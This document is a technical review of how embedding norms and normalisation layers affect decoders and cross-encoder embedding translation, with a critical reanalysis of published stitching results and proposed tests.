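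The experiment on small networks is consistent with this. Maiorca and colleagues trained three classifiers on CLIP embeddings of CIFAR-100 images, each with two hidden layers and no normalisation layers. One used ReLU as its activation function, one tanh and one cosine. They then gave every test embedding the same norm $\alpha$ and varied $\alpha$. Accuracy hardly depended on $\alpha$ with ReLU or tanh. With cosine, accuracy rose and fell repeatedly as $\alpha$ changed, and it matched the accuracy on the original embeddings when $\alpha$ was near the average norm of the data.

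They found the result for ReLU and tanh surprising because the networks have biases. The explanation is simple, at least at large norms. In the ReLU network, the biases become negligible. In the tanh network, the outputs of the first hidden layer approach 1 or −1, depending on the signs of the inputs to tanh, and those signs stop changing once $\alpha$ is large. The cosine function keeps oscillating as $\alpha$ grows.

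The experiment gave every embedding the same norm, which changed the overall scale and also removed the differences in norm between inputs. The classifiers evidently didn't need those differences. But CLIP is trained on cosine similarity, so its embeddings are a favourable case for discarding the norm. The task was also to name the object in a picture, and direction may well be enough for that.

### Normalisation layers

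A decoder that begins with layer normalisation is fully scale-invariant. As Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, point out, multiplying a vector $a$ by $\alpha$ also multiplies the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its coordinates by $\alpha$, so

$$\frac{\alpha a_i - \alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A linear layer can come before the normalisation if it has no bias. Layers after the normalisation can have biases and any activation function, because they receive the same input whatever $\alpha$ is.

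In practice, normalisation doesn't fully rescale very short embeddings, because software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.00001, a typical 768-dimensional embedding of length 1 comes out at 99.6% of its proper size, but one of length 0.01 comes out at about 11%.

Many recent language models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

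$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}} = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x_i}{\|x\|}.$$

This is L2 normalisation multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. If a decoder starts with RMSNorm, normalising its input beforehand changes nothing. (Learned gains then stretch the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes.)

Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, instead standardises each coordinate over a set of inputs, much as standard scaling does. Ba and colleagues note that its output is unchanged when the whole dataset is rescaled, but not when a single input is. This holds for the whole dataset only if the means and standard deviations are recomputed on the rescaled data. A trained decoder normally uses stored values, so a change in overall scale affects it too.

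Layer normalisation inside a network doesn't make the whole network invariant either. Most current language models update a vector $h$ in each layer by

$$h' = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)),$$

an arrangement called pre-norm. The update $F$ depends only on the direction of $h$, but the layer adds it to $h$ at full length. Suppose the update is (0, 1). It turns the vector (1, 0) by 45°, (4, 0) by 14° and (40, 0) by 1.4°. The next layer normalises the result, and so receives a different direction in each case. Multiplying the original vector by a constant has therefore changed what later layers compute, even though every layer normalises its input.

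RoBERTa, the model in the second experiment by Maiorca and colleagues, normalises after the addition instead. They chose one layer at a time, from the input embeddings to the output of the twelfth layer, set all the vectors there to norm $\alpha$, and measured the accuracy of a classifier trained on the final layer. Accuracy was 0.92 without rescaling, and once $\alpha$ passed a certain threshold, rescaling made a negligible difference. They had no firm explanation, but suspected that the normalisation layers helped and that the information the classifier needed was in the angles.

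The structure of the layers probably accounts for the threshold. Very long vectors make the attention scores so large that nearly all the weight goes to one token, and lengthening them further doesn't change this. The biases are negligible by then, so the vector and the output of attention grow in proportion, and the normalisation that follows cancels the growth. For very short vectors, the biases make up most of what the layer computes, so information about the input is lost.

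The RoBERTa experiment tests the effect of overall scale better than the effect of differences in norm between inputs. Layer normalisation already keeps the norms of token vectors nearly constant in models of this kind, so giving them all the same norm removed very little variation.

Insensitivity to the norm on one task doesn't guarantee it on another, as *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) shows for Pythia-410M, a small language model. The experiment changed either only the norm or only the direction of internal vectors, displacing them by the same distance in both cases. Their norms were typically 15 to 25. For a displacement of 1, changing the direction raised the model's prediction loss 42.9 times as much as changing the norm. For displacements of 10 or more, the ratio averaged 1.69. But on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, changing the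 norm lowered accuracy far more than changing the direction did.

### Wrong scale and lost differences

L2 normalisation removes the differences in norm between a decoder's inputs and may leave the inputs at the wrong overall scale. Multiplying every input by the same constant can correct the scale, but it can't restore the differences.

The classifier with scores $z_1$ and $z_2 + 1$ illustrates both. If its usual inputs all have norms near 3.16, multiplying the normalised vectors by 3.16 restores the original predictions. Suppose instead that it receives both (3, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). The first belongs to class one and the second, with scores of 0.6 and 1.2, to class two. They have the same direction, so L2 normalisation sends both to (0.95, 0.32). A multiplier above 1.58 puts both in class one and a smaller one puts both in class two, so no multiplier classifies both correctly.

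A scale-invariant decoder gives the same output for two embeddings that differ only in length, whether or not they are normalised. Losing the norm in translation therefore doesn't affect its output. If the task needs the norm, the decoder was already making mistakes on its own encoder's embeddings.

Overall scale can matter even during training, when a network can adapt. Zhang and Sennrich trained an English–German translation model with RMSNorm and again with plain L2 normalisation, which differs only by the factor $\sqrt{d}$. On two test sets, the model scored 22.4 and 23.7 with RMSNorm, 20.7 and 22.0 with L2 normalisation, and 21.7 and 23.4 with no normalisation. These are BLEU scores, which are based on overlap with human translations. Learned gains could have made up the missing factor, but evidently they did not.

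Inverse relative projection is the method that depends most on this distinction, because it recovers only a direction from the cosines with the anchors. Maiorca and colleagues subtract the source mean from each embedding before taking the cosines. Once they have the direction in the target space, they undo the normalisation and centring with the target anchors' statistics, which gives every vector a typical length. To support this, they plotted the norms of embeddings from several image encoders on CIFAR-100 and found roughly Gaussian curves with one peak and few outliers. A single peak makes the average a sensible choice, but the wider the curve, the more individual norms differ from that average, and a decoder that responds to norm may use those differences.

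A decoder without biases can still change its output when the method discards distances from the mean. Scale invariance means that the output stays the same as an embedding moves along a line from the origin, but this method moves it along a line from the mean. For example, a classifier without biases might use the two coordinates as its scores, with the mean at (2, 1). The embedding (2, 3) and all its positive multiples belong to class two. This embedding lies 2 units from the mean. If the typical distance is 0.5, the method returns (2, 1.5), which belongs to class one. This happens because $W(m + v) = Wv + Wm$, where $W$ is the weight matrix, $m$ the mean and $v$ the centred embedding, so $Wm$ acts as a bias.

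Maiorca and colleagues tested the method by passing translated embeddings to classifiers trained on other encoders:

| Dataset | Own encoder | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| N24News (news topics) | 0.70 | 0.55 |

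The classifiers work without the original norms, but accuracy falls by 0.03 to 0.20. Some of the loss must come from errors in direction, because solving for a direction is unstable when many anchors are alike. To reduce the instability, the method repeatedly picks the anchor least similar to those already chosen and stops when the remaining ones are too similar. It does this several times from different starting points and averages the results. Across different settings of this procedure on TREC, accuracy correlated at 0.7 with the cosine between the translated embeddings and their targets, so better directions went with better accuracy. However, nobody put the correct norms back to see how much of the remaining loss would disappear.

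### Decoders trained on unit-length inputs

One can avoid the assumption by building invariance into the decoder. Maiorca and colleagues did this with autoencoders that compress images into 500 numbers. In one version the decoder received the embeddings as they were. In the other, an L2 normalisation step came first, during training as well as afterwards. They trained each kind of autoencoder twice from different random starts, fitted a map on 1,000 anchors, and used the second decoder to reconstruct images from the first encoder's translated embeddings. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions, first for the ordinary decoder and then for the one with unit-length inputs:

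| Map | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Linear | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.05 |
| Linear made orthogonal | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.08 |
| Orthogonal | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.07 |

The decoders that could not use the norm did about as well as the others, and slightly better in ten of the sixteen cases. Reconstruction is a demanding test because the decoder has to reproduce properties like brightness, which one might expect the norm to encode. When the encoder and decoder train together with normalisation between them, the encoder has to put all such information in the direction. Normalisation removes only one of 500 degrees of freedom, so the direction has plenty of room for it.

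The differences are about as small as the rounding. The comparison also leaves out the errors of the unstitched autoencoders, so we can't tell whether the normalised ones translated better or were better to begin with. Both versions used standard scaling when fitting the map, so the norms were available to the map and only the decoder didn't use them. The experiment supports training decoders on directions if one plans to translate into their space later, but it isn't evidence that a decoder trained on ordinary embeddings could do without their norms.

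### Images in language models

Models that answer questions about pictures usually join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector called a visual token. A small network called the adapter then converts these vectors into inputs that the language model processes alongside the text. The language model has normalisation in every layer, so the length of the visual tokens might not matter.

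Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured average norms in four such models:

| Model | Visual tokens before the adapter | Visual tokens after the adapter | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 138 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 |

Visual tokens enter the language model with norms about 6 to 66 times those of text tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, often by a factor of 10 to 100, in all nine combinations of image encoder and language model it covers.

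All these language models use the pre-norm arrangement, in which a long vector turns less. If an update has length $C$ and makes an angle $\varphi$ with the vector $h$, it turns $h$ by an angle $\theta$ given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\|h\| + C\cos\varphi}.$$

Li and colleagues therefore predicted that visual tokens would change direction more slowly than text tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's vector and its vector one layer earlier, and found it was higher for visual tokens. The gap was largest in LLaVA and Qwen, which have the largest mismatch in norm. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) likewise finds that visual tokens change very little as they pass through the language model.

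The exception was Ovis 2.5, which builds its visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual vectors. These have an average norm of 64, compared with 1.38 for text, yet visual and text tokens change direction at nearly the same rate, so a large norm is evidently not enough to make a token change slowly. The formula assumes that both kinds of token receive updates of the same size, which may not be true for Ovis.

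Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the mismatch weakens attention between words and the parts of a picture they refer to. It assumes that tokens turn in random directions, so that related tokens drift apart, and shows that they drift faster when one turns much more than the other. But the proof holds the product of the tangents of the two turning angles fixed. Shortening the visual tokens makes them turn faster without slowing the text tokens, which makes the drift worse under the same assumptions. If text tokens turn by 45° per layer and visual tokens by 1.4°, the expected cosine between them falls to 71% of its value in one layer. If both turn by 45°, it falls to 50%. The proof therefore doesn't explain why shortening visual tokens should help, and the case for doing so depends on experiments.

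In those experiments, they added one layer normalisation after the adapter and set its initial gain so that visual tokens started at the average norm of text tokens. This takes a very small gain, about 0.01 to 0.02, which also shrinks the training signal that reaches the adapter and the image encoder. A second version of the method enlarges that signal to compensate. The scores are percentages:

| Language model and benchmark | No added layer | Added layer | With compensation |
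|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, average of nine | 59.0 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MM-Star (pictures) | 37.7 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU (text only) | 45.2 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of nine | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MM-Star (pictures) | 50.3 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU (text only) | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.7 |

The gains are clear for Llama and small for Qwen, with one random seed for each. The biggest improvement is on MMLU, a text-only test. The length of visual tokens can't directly affect results on that test, so the added layer must have changed what the language model learned during training.

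The added layer both lowers the overall scale of the visual tokens and evens out their norms, which varied widely in LLaVA (a standard deviation of 45.6 around a mean of 40.0). Layer normalisation with the usual initial gain of 1 would only even out the norms. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the gain had barely changed after the first stage of training, so the visual tokens stayed about 50 times as long as text tokens. They don't give benchmark scores for that version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from overall scale alone.

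Shorter input vectors are not always better for a language model. Zeng and Tan's compressed sentence vectors stopped working when they were made too short. The pre-norm formula suggests a possible reason why these vectors differ from visual tokens. A vector that summarises a whole passage may need to pass through many layers nearly unchanged, while a visual token may need to change a good deal before the model can relate it to words. The right length therefore depends on the decoder, even when the decoder normalises its input at every layer.

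## What the stitching experiments show

Maiorca and colleagues claim that text relies more on the norm than images do. They base this on two sets of stitching results, one with standard scaling and one with L2 normalisation. In both sets, the classifiers were trained on raw embeddings.

### The set-up and the results

The text encoders were two versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-R (a multilingual version of RoBERTa), ELECTRA, ALBERT and the text half of CLIP. The image encoders were four vision transformers, the image half of CLIP and one or two convolutional networks. The paper's main text gives the number of image encoders as six, but its appendix lists seven. All the text and image encoders stayed fixed throughout.

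The image tasks were to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 with either 20 broad classes or 100 narrow ones). The text tasks were to sort questions by type (TREC), news stories by topic (AG News), encyclopedia entries by subject (DBpedia) and film reviews by whether the writer liked the film (IMDB).

The main classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with flat boundaries. Maiorca and colleagues ran every pair of encoder and decoder five times and fitted all the maps to the same random anchors, about as many as the space has dimensions. The table gives the SVMs' average accuracy in pairs of figures, the first for standard scaling and the second for L2 normalisation.

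| Dataset | Own encoder | Affine | Linear | Linear made orthogonal | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 0.85 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.73, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.83, 0.65 | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.84 |
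| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.61 | 0.81, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| AG News | 0.73 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.64 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.60 |
| IMDB | 0.61 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.59 |

Translation works well. With the best map for each dataset, accuracy is only 0.02 to 0.12 below what the classifier achieves on its own encoder.

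They repeated the experiment with MLPs, small networks of three linear layers with activation functions between them. Subtracting the accuracy with L2 normalisation from the accuracy with standard scaling gives the cost of L2 normalisation. Averaged over the four text datasets and the five image datasets, it comes to:

| Map | SVM, text | SVM, images | MLP, text | MLP, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
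| Affine | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.004 |
| Linear | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Linear made orthogonal | −0.063 | −0.004 | −0.085 | −0.018 |
| Orthogonal | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

A negative number means that L2 normalisation did better. The published accuracies have only two decimal places, so the third decimal here is unreliable.

### Does text rely more on the norm?

These averages give the claim very little support. With SVMs and orthogonal maps, L2 normalisation lowers the average score by 0.025 for text and 0.018 for images. DBpedia accounts for more than half of the drop for text, and without it the average drop is 0.013, which is smaller than the drop for images. IMDB could hardly have shown a drop, because classifiers score only 0.61 there even on their own encoder's embeddings, and guessing gives 0.50.

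Scores drop by far the most with the linear maps, and the average drop is nearly the same for text and images. TREC falls the furthest, from 0.74 to 0.44, which may have suggested the claim about text, but MNIST falls almost as far, from 0.89 to 0.61.

With affine maps, the SVMs did at least as well after L2 normalisation as after standard scaling on all nine datasets. L2 normalisation removes the source norms whichever map comes next, so if classification depended on those norms, performance should have dropped with affine maps too. An affine map can give its outputs different lengths, but here the targets all had length one, and the map could not have recovered norms that were missing from its input. The simpler explanation is that these classifiers made little use of the norm, although a better fit could have made up for the lost information on every dataset. If the simpler explanation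 is right, the drops in performance with the other maps would then come mostly from how well each map fits.

On TREC, the MLPs reached only 0.41 on their own encoders' embeddings, where the SVMs had reached 0.87, so they had evidently learned the task badly. After L2 normalisation, they scored higher on translated embeddings than on the ones they had trained on, with 0.49 for an orthogonal map and 0.51 for an affine map. After standard scaling, they scored 0.41 and 0.40. The improvement probably reflects poor training more than anything about norms, but it explains why the average drop for text is small. Without TREC, the orthogonal maps lower the MLPs' text scores by an average of 0.033. Most of that drop again comes from DBpedia, where the score falls from 0.56 to 0.49.

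DBpedia is therefore the only dataset where L2 normalisation noticeably lowers scores under orthogonal maps with both kinds of classifier. Even there, under the affine map, normalisation does not lower scores with SVMs and lowers them by only 0.02 with MLPs.

### How large are these differences compared with the spread?

Maiorca and colleagues report a spread with every average. With SVMs and orthogonal maps, the average for DBpedia changes by 0.06 between the two treatments, and the spread is 0.22 under both. For TREC, the average changes by 0.02, and the spreads are 0.11 and 0.12. For MNIST, the average falls by 0.01, and the spreads are 0.02 and 0.04.

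Maiorca's thesis describes these spreads as standard deviations over random seeds, but they must also include differences between encoders. On DBpedia, the spread is 0.23 for classifiers applied to their own encoders' embeddings, and an SVM trained on fixed embeddings would hardly vary that much from one seed to the next.

A small change in accuracy could be meaningful even if accuracy varies widely between encoders. Both treatments used the same encoders, so one could subtract the two accuracies for each pair, and the differences might be consistent even if the accuracies are not. But the published tables contain only averages, so one can't tell from them alone whether a drop of 0.02 is real. Treating the pairs as independent would also exaggerate the precision, since each of the seven text encoders appears in 12 of the 42 ordered pairs.

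With SVMs and orthogonal maps, L2 normalisation widens the spread on every image dataset, for example from 0.04 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10, but barely changes it on text. So some image encoders may lose much more than the average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

### Better evidence for the claim

Decoders trained without the norm provide some support for the claim. In another chapter of the 2024 thesis, Moschella trained classifiers on relative representations, which consist only of cosines with the anchors, and compared them with classifiers trained on ordinary embeddings, without stitching in either case. On text, relative representations lowered the F1 score (out of 100) from 91.7 to 88.1 on TREC, from 98.6 to 97.4 on DBpedia, and from 55.4 to 48.9 when predicting the exact star rating of Amazon reviews. With four image encoders, they lowered it by 0.6 to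 1.8 points on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 and by 0.7 to 2.1 points on ImageNet.

The losses on text are somewhat larger, as one would expect if text classifiers benefited more from the norm. But the tasks differ in difficulty, and replacing an embedding with a list of cosines also loses other information when the anchors are too few or too similar. A fairer comparison would train one classifier on full embeddings and another on the same embeddings scaled to length one.

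### The trouble with the linear maps

The linear results need more caution than the others, partly because of the number of anchors. Least squares fits one weight per source dimension for each coordinate of the target. With 768 source dimensions and 768 anchors, it can usually reproduce every anchor exactly, including the noise, so the map may do badly on new inputs. With fewer anchors, there are many exact solutions, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights. With many more anchors, the noise tends to average out.

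This happens on CIFAR-100 when the number of anchors varies. Maiorca notes that the linear map's accuracy drops sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors and then recovers, while the orthogonal map has the highest median accuracy from about 300 anchors onwards. The tables above use roughly the number of anchors at which a linear map performs worst.

The autoencoder experiments by Maiorca and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used standard scaling throughout, so removing the norm cannot explain the results. With 1,000 anchors in 500 dimensions, the linear map did about as well as the affine map. With 500 anchors, and spaces of 250 or 500 dimensions, the linear map's errors were 0.11 to 0.16, against 0.02 to 0.06 for the affine map. Mixing spaces of different sizes may also have contributed to this gap. The affine map probably has lower errors because gradient descent stops before the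 map fits the noise exactly.

Two columns of the L2 results may also have their labels swapped. On all nine datasets, the SVM averages under "linear made orthogonal" with L2 normalisation are within 0.01 of those under "linear" with standard scaling, and the spreads are within 0.02.

The theory also supports a swap. Halving a source coordinate makes least squares double the corresponding weights, so the predictions stay the same, provided there are enough anchors to determine the map. Rescaling the coordinates should therefore barely affect a linear map's predictions. An orthogonal map cannot compensate in this way, because its stretching factors are all one. L2 normalisation leaves the coordinates on uneven scales, so it should hurt an orthogonal map more.

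If the labels are swapped, L2 normalisation doesn't lower the scores of the linear maps, but it lowers those of the maps made orthogonal by about 0.08 on text and 0.15 on images. The swap is an inference from the numbers, and it fits the MLP results less well, where the two columns agree to within 0.02 except on TREC (0.37 and 0.47). The conference paper and the theses of Moschella and Maiorca all use the same labels, so confirming the swap would take the original code or a new run. Whether or not the labels are swapped, normalisation doesn't clearly lower scores more on text than on images.

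The labels matter more for the revised claim about linear maps in Maiorca's thesis, which cites falls of 0.30 on TREC, 0.28 on MNIST and 0.18 on both Fashion-MNIST and DBpedia. These figures match the table, and two of the four datasets contain images. But if the labels are wrong, those falls occurred with the other map.

### What else changes along with the norm

Even with reliable labels, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the norm, because standard scaling also corrects the offset, the spread of the coordinates and the overall scale. Evening out the spread could matter more for text than for images, since many text encoders produce a few very large coordinates.

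The encoders' overall scales could differ greatly. Maiorca and colleagues measured the average norms of twelve of the encoders on N24News, a collection of news articles with photographs. The six text encoders ranged from 11.1 for RoBERTa to 32.3 for ALBERT, with a mean of about 17. The six image encoders ranged from 11.6 to 90.5, with a mean of about 48. When a classifier trained on vectors of length 90 receives a vector of length one, its biases have 90 times as much relative weight.

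The paper describes no step that restores a typical length after L2 normalisation, and relies instead on the decoder being scale-invariant. If there was no such step, the image classifiers received inputs that were further from their usual scale than the text classifiers did. This could have made normalisation look more harmful for images than it was, and so hidden a real difference in the other direction. The good results with affine maps suggest that the effect was small on average, but it may explain why L2 normalisation made the image results with SVMs more uneven.

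### The explanation from word frequency

Maiorca and colleagues cite Oyama and colleagues to explain why text embeddings supposedly rely on the norm. But Oyama and colleagues studied word vectors and embeddings at single positions in a text, while the stitched embeddings represent whole questions, articles and reviews, which have no single word frequency. Oyama and colleagues also found only a correlation, so the explanation would need separate evidence even if text did lose more accuracy than images.

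### Cleaner tests

The three tests below are proposals and don't come from any of the papers discussed here.

To test whether an embedding's distance from the mean affects translation accuracy, one can subtract the mean from each set of anchors, scale every anchor to unit length, and fit one orthogonal map. The map then translates the centred test embeddings in two versions. The first divides each embedding by its own length, and the second divides them all by their typical length. Both versions then multiply the result by the typical length in the target space and add the target mean. Because the map, offset and overall scale are the same, any difference in accuracy must come from the differences in distance from the mean, which only the second version keeps. The same comparison without centring would test the raw norm.

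**Shuffling the norms** exchanges them at random between inputs while keeping the direction of every embedding. For example, if (3, 4) and (0, 10) exchange norms, they become (6, 8) and (0, 5). This breaks only the link between each norm and its input, and leaves the distribution of norms, including its overall scale, unchanged.

The first test should use the decoder's own encoder, so that translation can't interfere, and compare three versions of the embeddings: the originals, the ones with shuffled norms, and a set in which every embedding has the average norm. If accuracy is the same for all three, the decoder doesn't use the norm, and losing it in translation does no harm. If only shuffling lowers accuracy, wrong norms cause errors, but the decoder doesn't need the right ones. If using the average norm lowers accuracy as well, the decoder relies on the differences in norm between embeddings.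 Klubička and Kelleher randomised norms for a similar purpose, but they did not study translation.

**Translate the norm and the direction separately.** Fit a map for the directions, and fit a second, much simpler function for the norms. With $x$ and $y$ as the source and target embeddings of the same anchor, it could be

$$\log \|y\| \approx a + b \log \|x\|.$$

If $b$ is close to zero, the source norm barely predicts the target norm, at least through a power law. If $b = -0.5$, an embedding four times as long as another in the source space is half as long in the target space. No linear map can reverse the order of lengths this way for two inputs with the same direction.

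The decoder then receives the translated directions with three different lengths:

1. the average norm in the target space
2. the norm predicted from the source norm
3. the norm that the target encoder actually gives to the same input

The third is available only in an experiment, since someone who had the target embedding wouldn't need a translation. The improvement from the first to the third shows how much the decoder could gain from correct norms, given these directions. The improvement from the first to the second shows how much of that gain is achievable with the source norm. (A control that predicts the target norm from the source direction would show whether the source norm was needed at all.)

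All three tests should report differences for each pair of encoders, not just averages, and should include at least one task where the norm is known to matter. Topic classification is a poor choice. Document search would be better, with a retriever like the Contriever model that Feng and Watanabe trained with QNorm, which did clearly worse without document norms.

### How later methods treat the norm

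Most later work on translation has kept to one treatment. In the 2024 thesis, Moschella reprints the stitching tables, repeats the claim about text and still recommends standard scaling. Maiorca also reprints the tables, but makes the narrower claim about linear maps and adds that the temperature argument for scale invariance strictly requires a layer without biases.

Maiorca's thesis also contains a version of inverse relative projection, which Maiorca and colleagues introduced in 2024. This version uses L2 normalisation but corrects the offset and overall scale too. The chapter doesn't compare this treatment with standard scaling, and we can't compare its results with the 2023 tables because it uses different sets of encoders and a different kind of map.

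In one of its experiments, the method translated sentence embeddings from Spanish, French and Japanese encoders into the space of an English one, and the average cosine with the correct English embedding was 0.97 for each language. Cosines ignore length, so this score would have been the same whatever the embeddings' norms were. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because two different sentences in one encoder's space already had an average cosine of 0.93.

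The same limitation applies to vec2vec, the method that needs no anchors. Its training losses use squared distances and dot products, both of which depend on length. But *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* evaluates the translations by their average cosine with the correct vector, how often the correct vector is the nearest, and its average rank. All three measures depend only on angles, so errors in length would not change the scores. For translation from the text encoder GTR to another called Granite, the average cosine was 0.81, and the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 in 99% of cases.

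A simpler successor removes the norm at the start. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, centres each set of embeddings, scales every vector to length one and then proceeds in three stages:

1. Group the embeddings in each space into clusters, and match the clusters by comparing their pattern of similarities to one another. Use the matched cluster centres as anchors, and pair each source embedding with the average of the target embeddings that seem closest to it.
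2. Fit an orthogonal map to these approximate pairs by Procrustes analysis.
3. Translate the source embeddings, find their nearest neighbours in the target space, fit a new map, and blend it with the old one. Repeat this many times, then make one final correction using clusters.

This process reintroduces differences in length, but they are unrelated to the original norms. The average of several unit vectors is longer when they point in similar directions, and Procrustes analysis gives longer vectors more influence on the map. As the method is described, a source embedding whose apparent neighbours lie close together therefore has more influence than one whose neighbours are scattered. This is probably helpful, since close neighbours suggest a more reliable match. Blending orthogonal maps also shortens the translated vectors. For example, averaging two rotations in a plane that differ by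 60° multiplies every length by 0.87. The shortening does not affect a search by cosine, but a decoder that responds to length would need the vectors rescaled.

Researchers who translate word vectors between languages have been more willing to compare treatments. Zhang and colleagues compared normalised vectors with untreated ones, and Aboagye, in *Normalization of Language Embeddings for Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested a new treatment against both centring and scaling to length one. The new treatment evens out the directions in which a language's vectors are most stretched and leaves the others unchanged. It beat the earlier treatments with every alignment method and on every task in the study, including word translation and classifying documents across languages. The gain came from making the overall shapes of the two spaces more alike, which is further evidence that changing the normalisation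 can improve a translation for reasons other than the information in individual norms.
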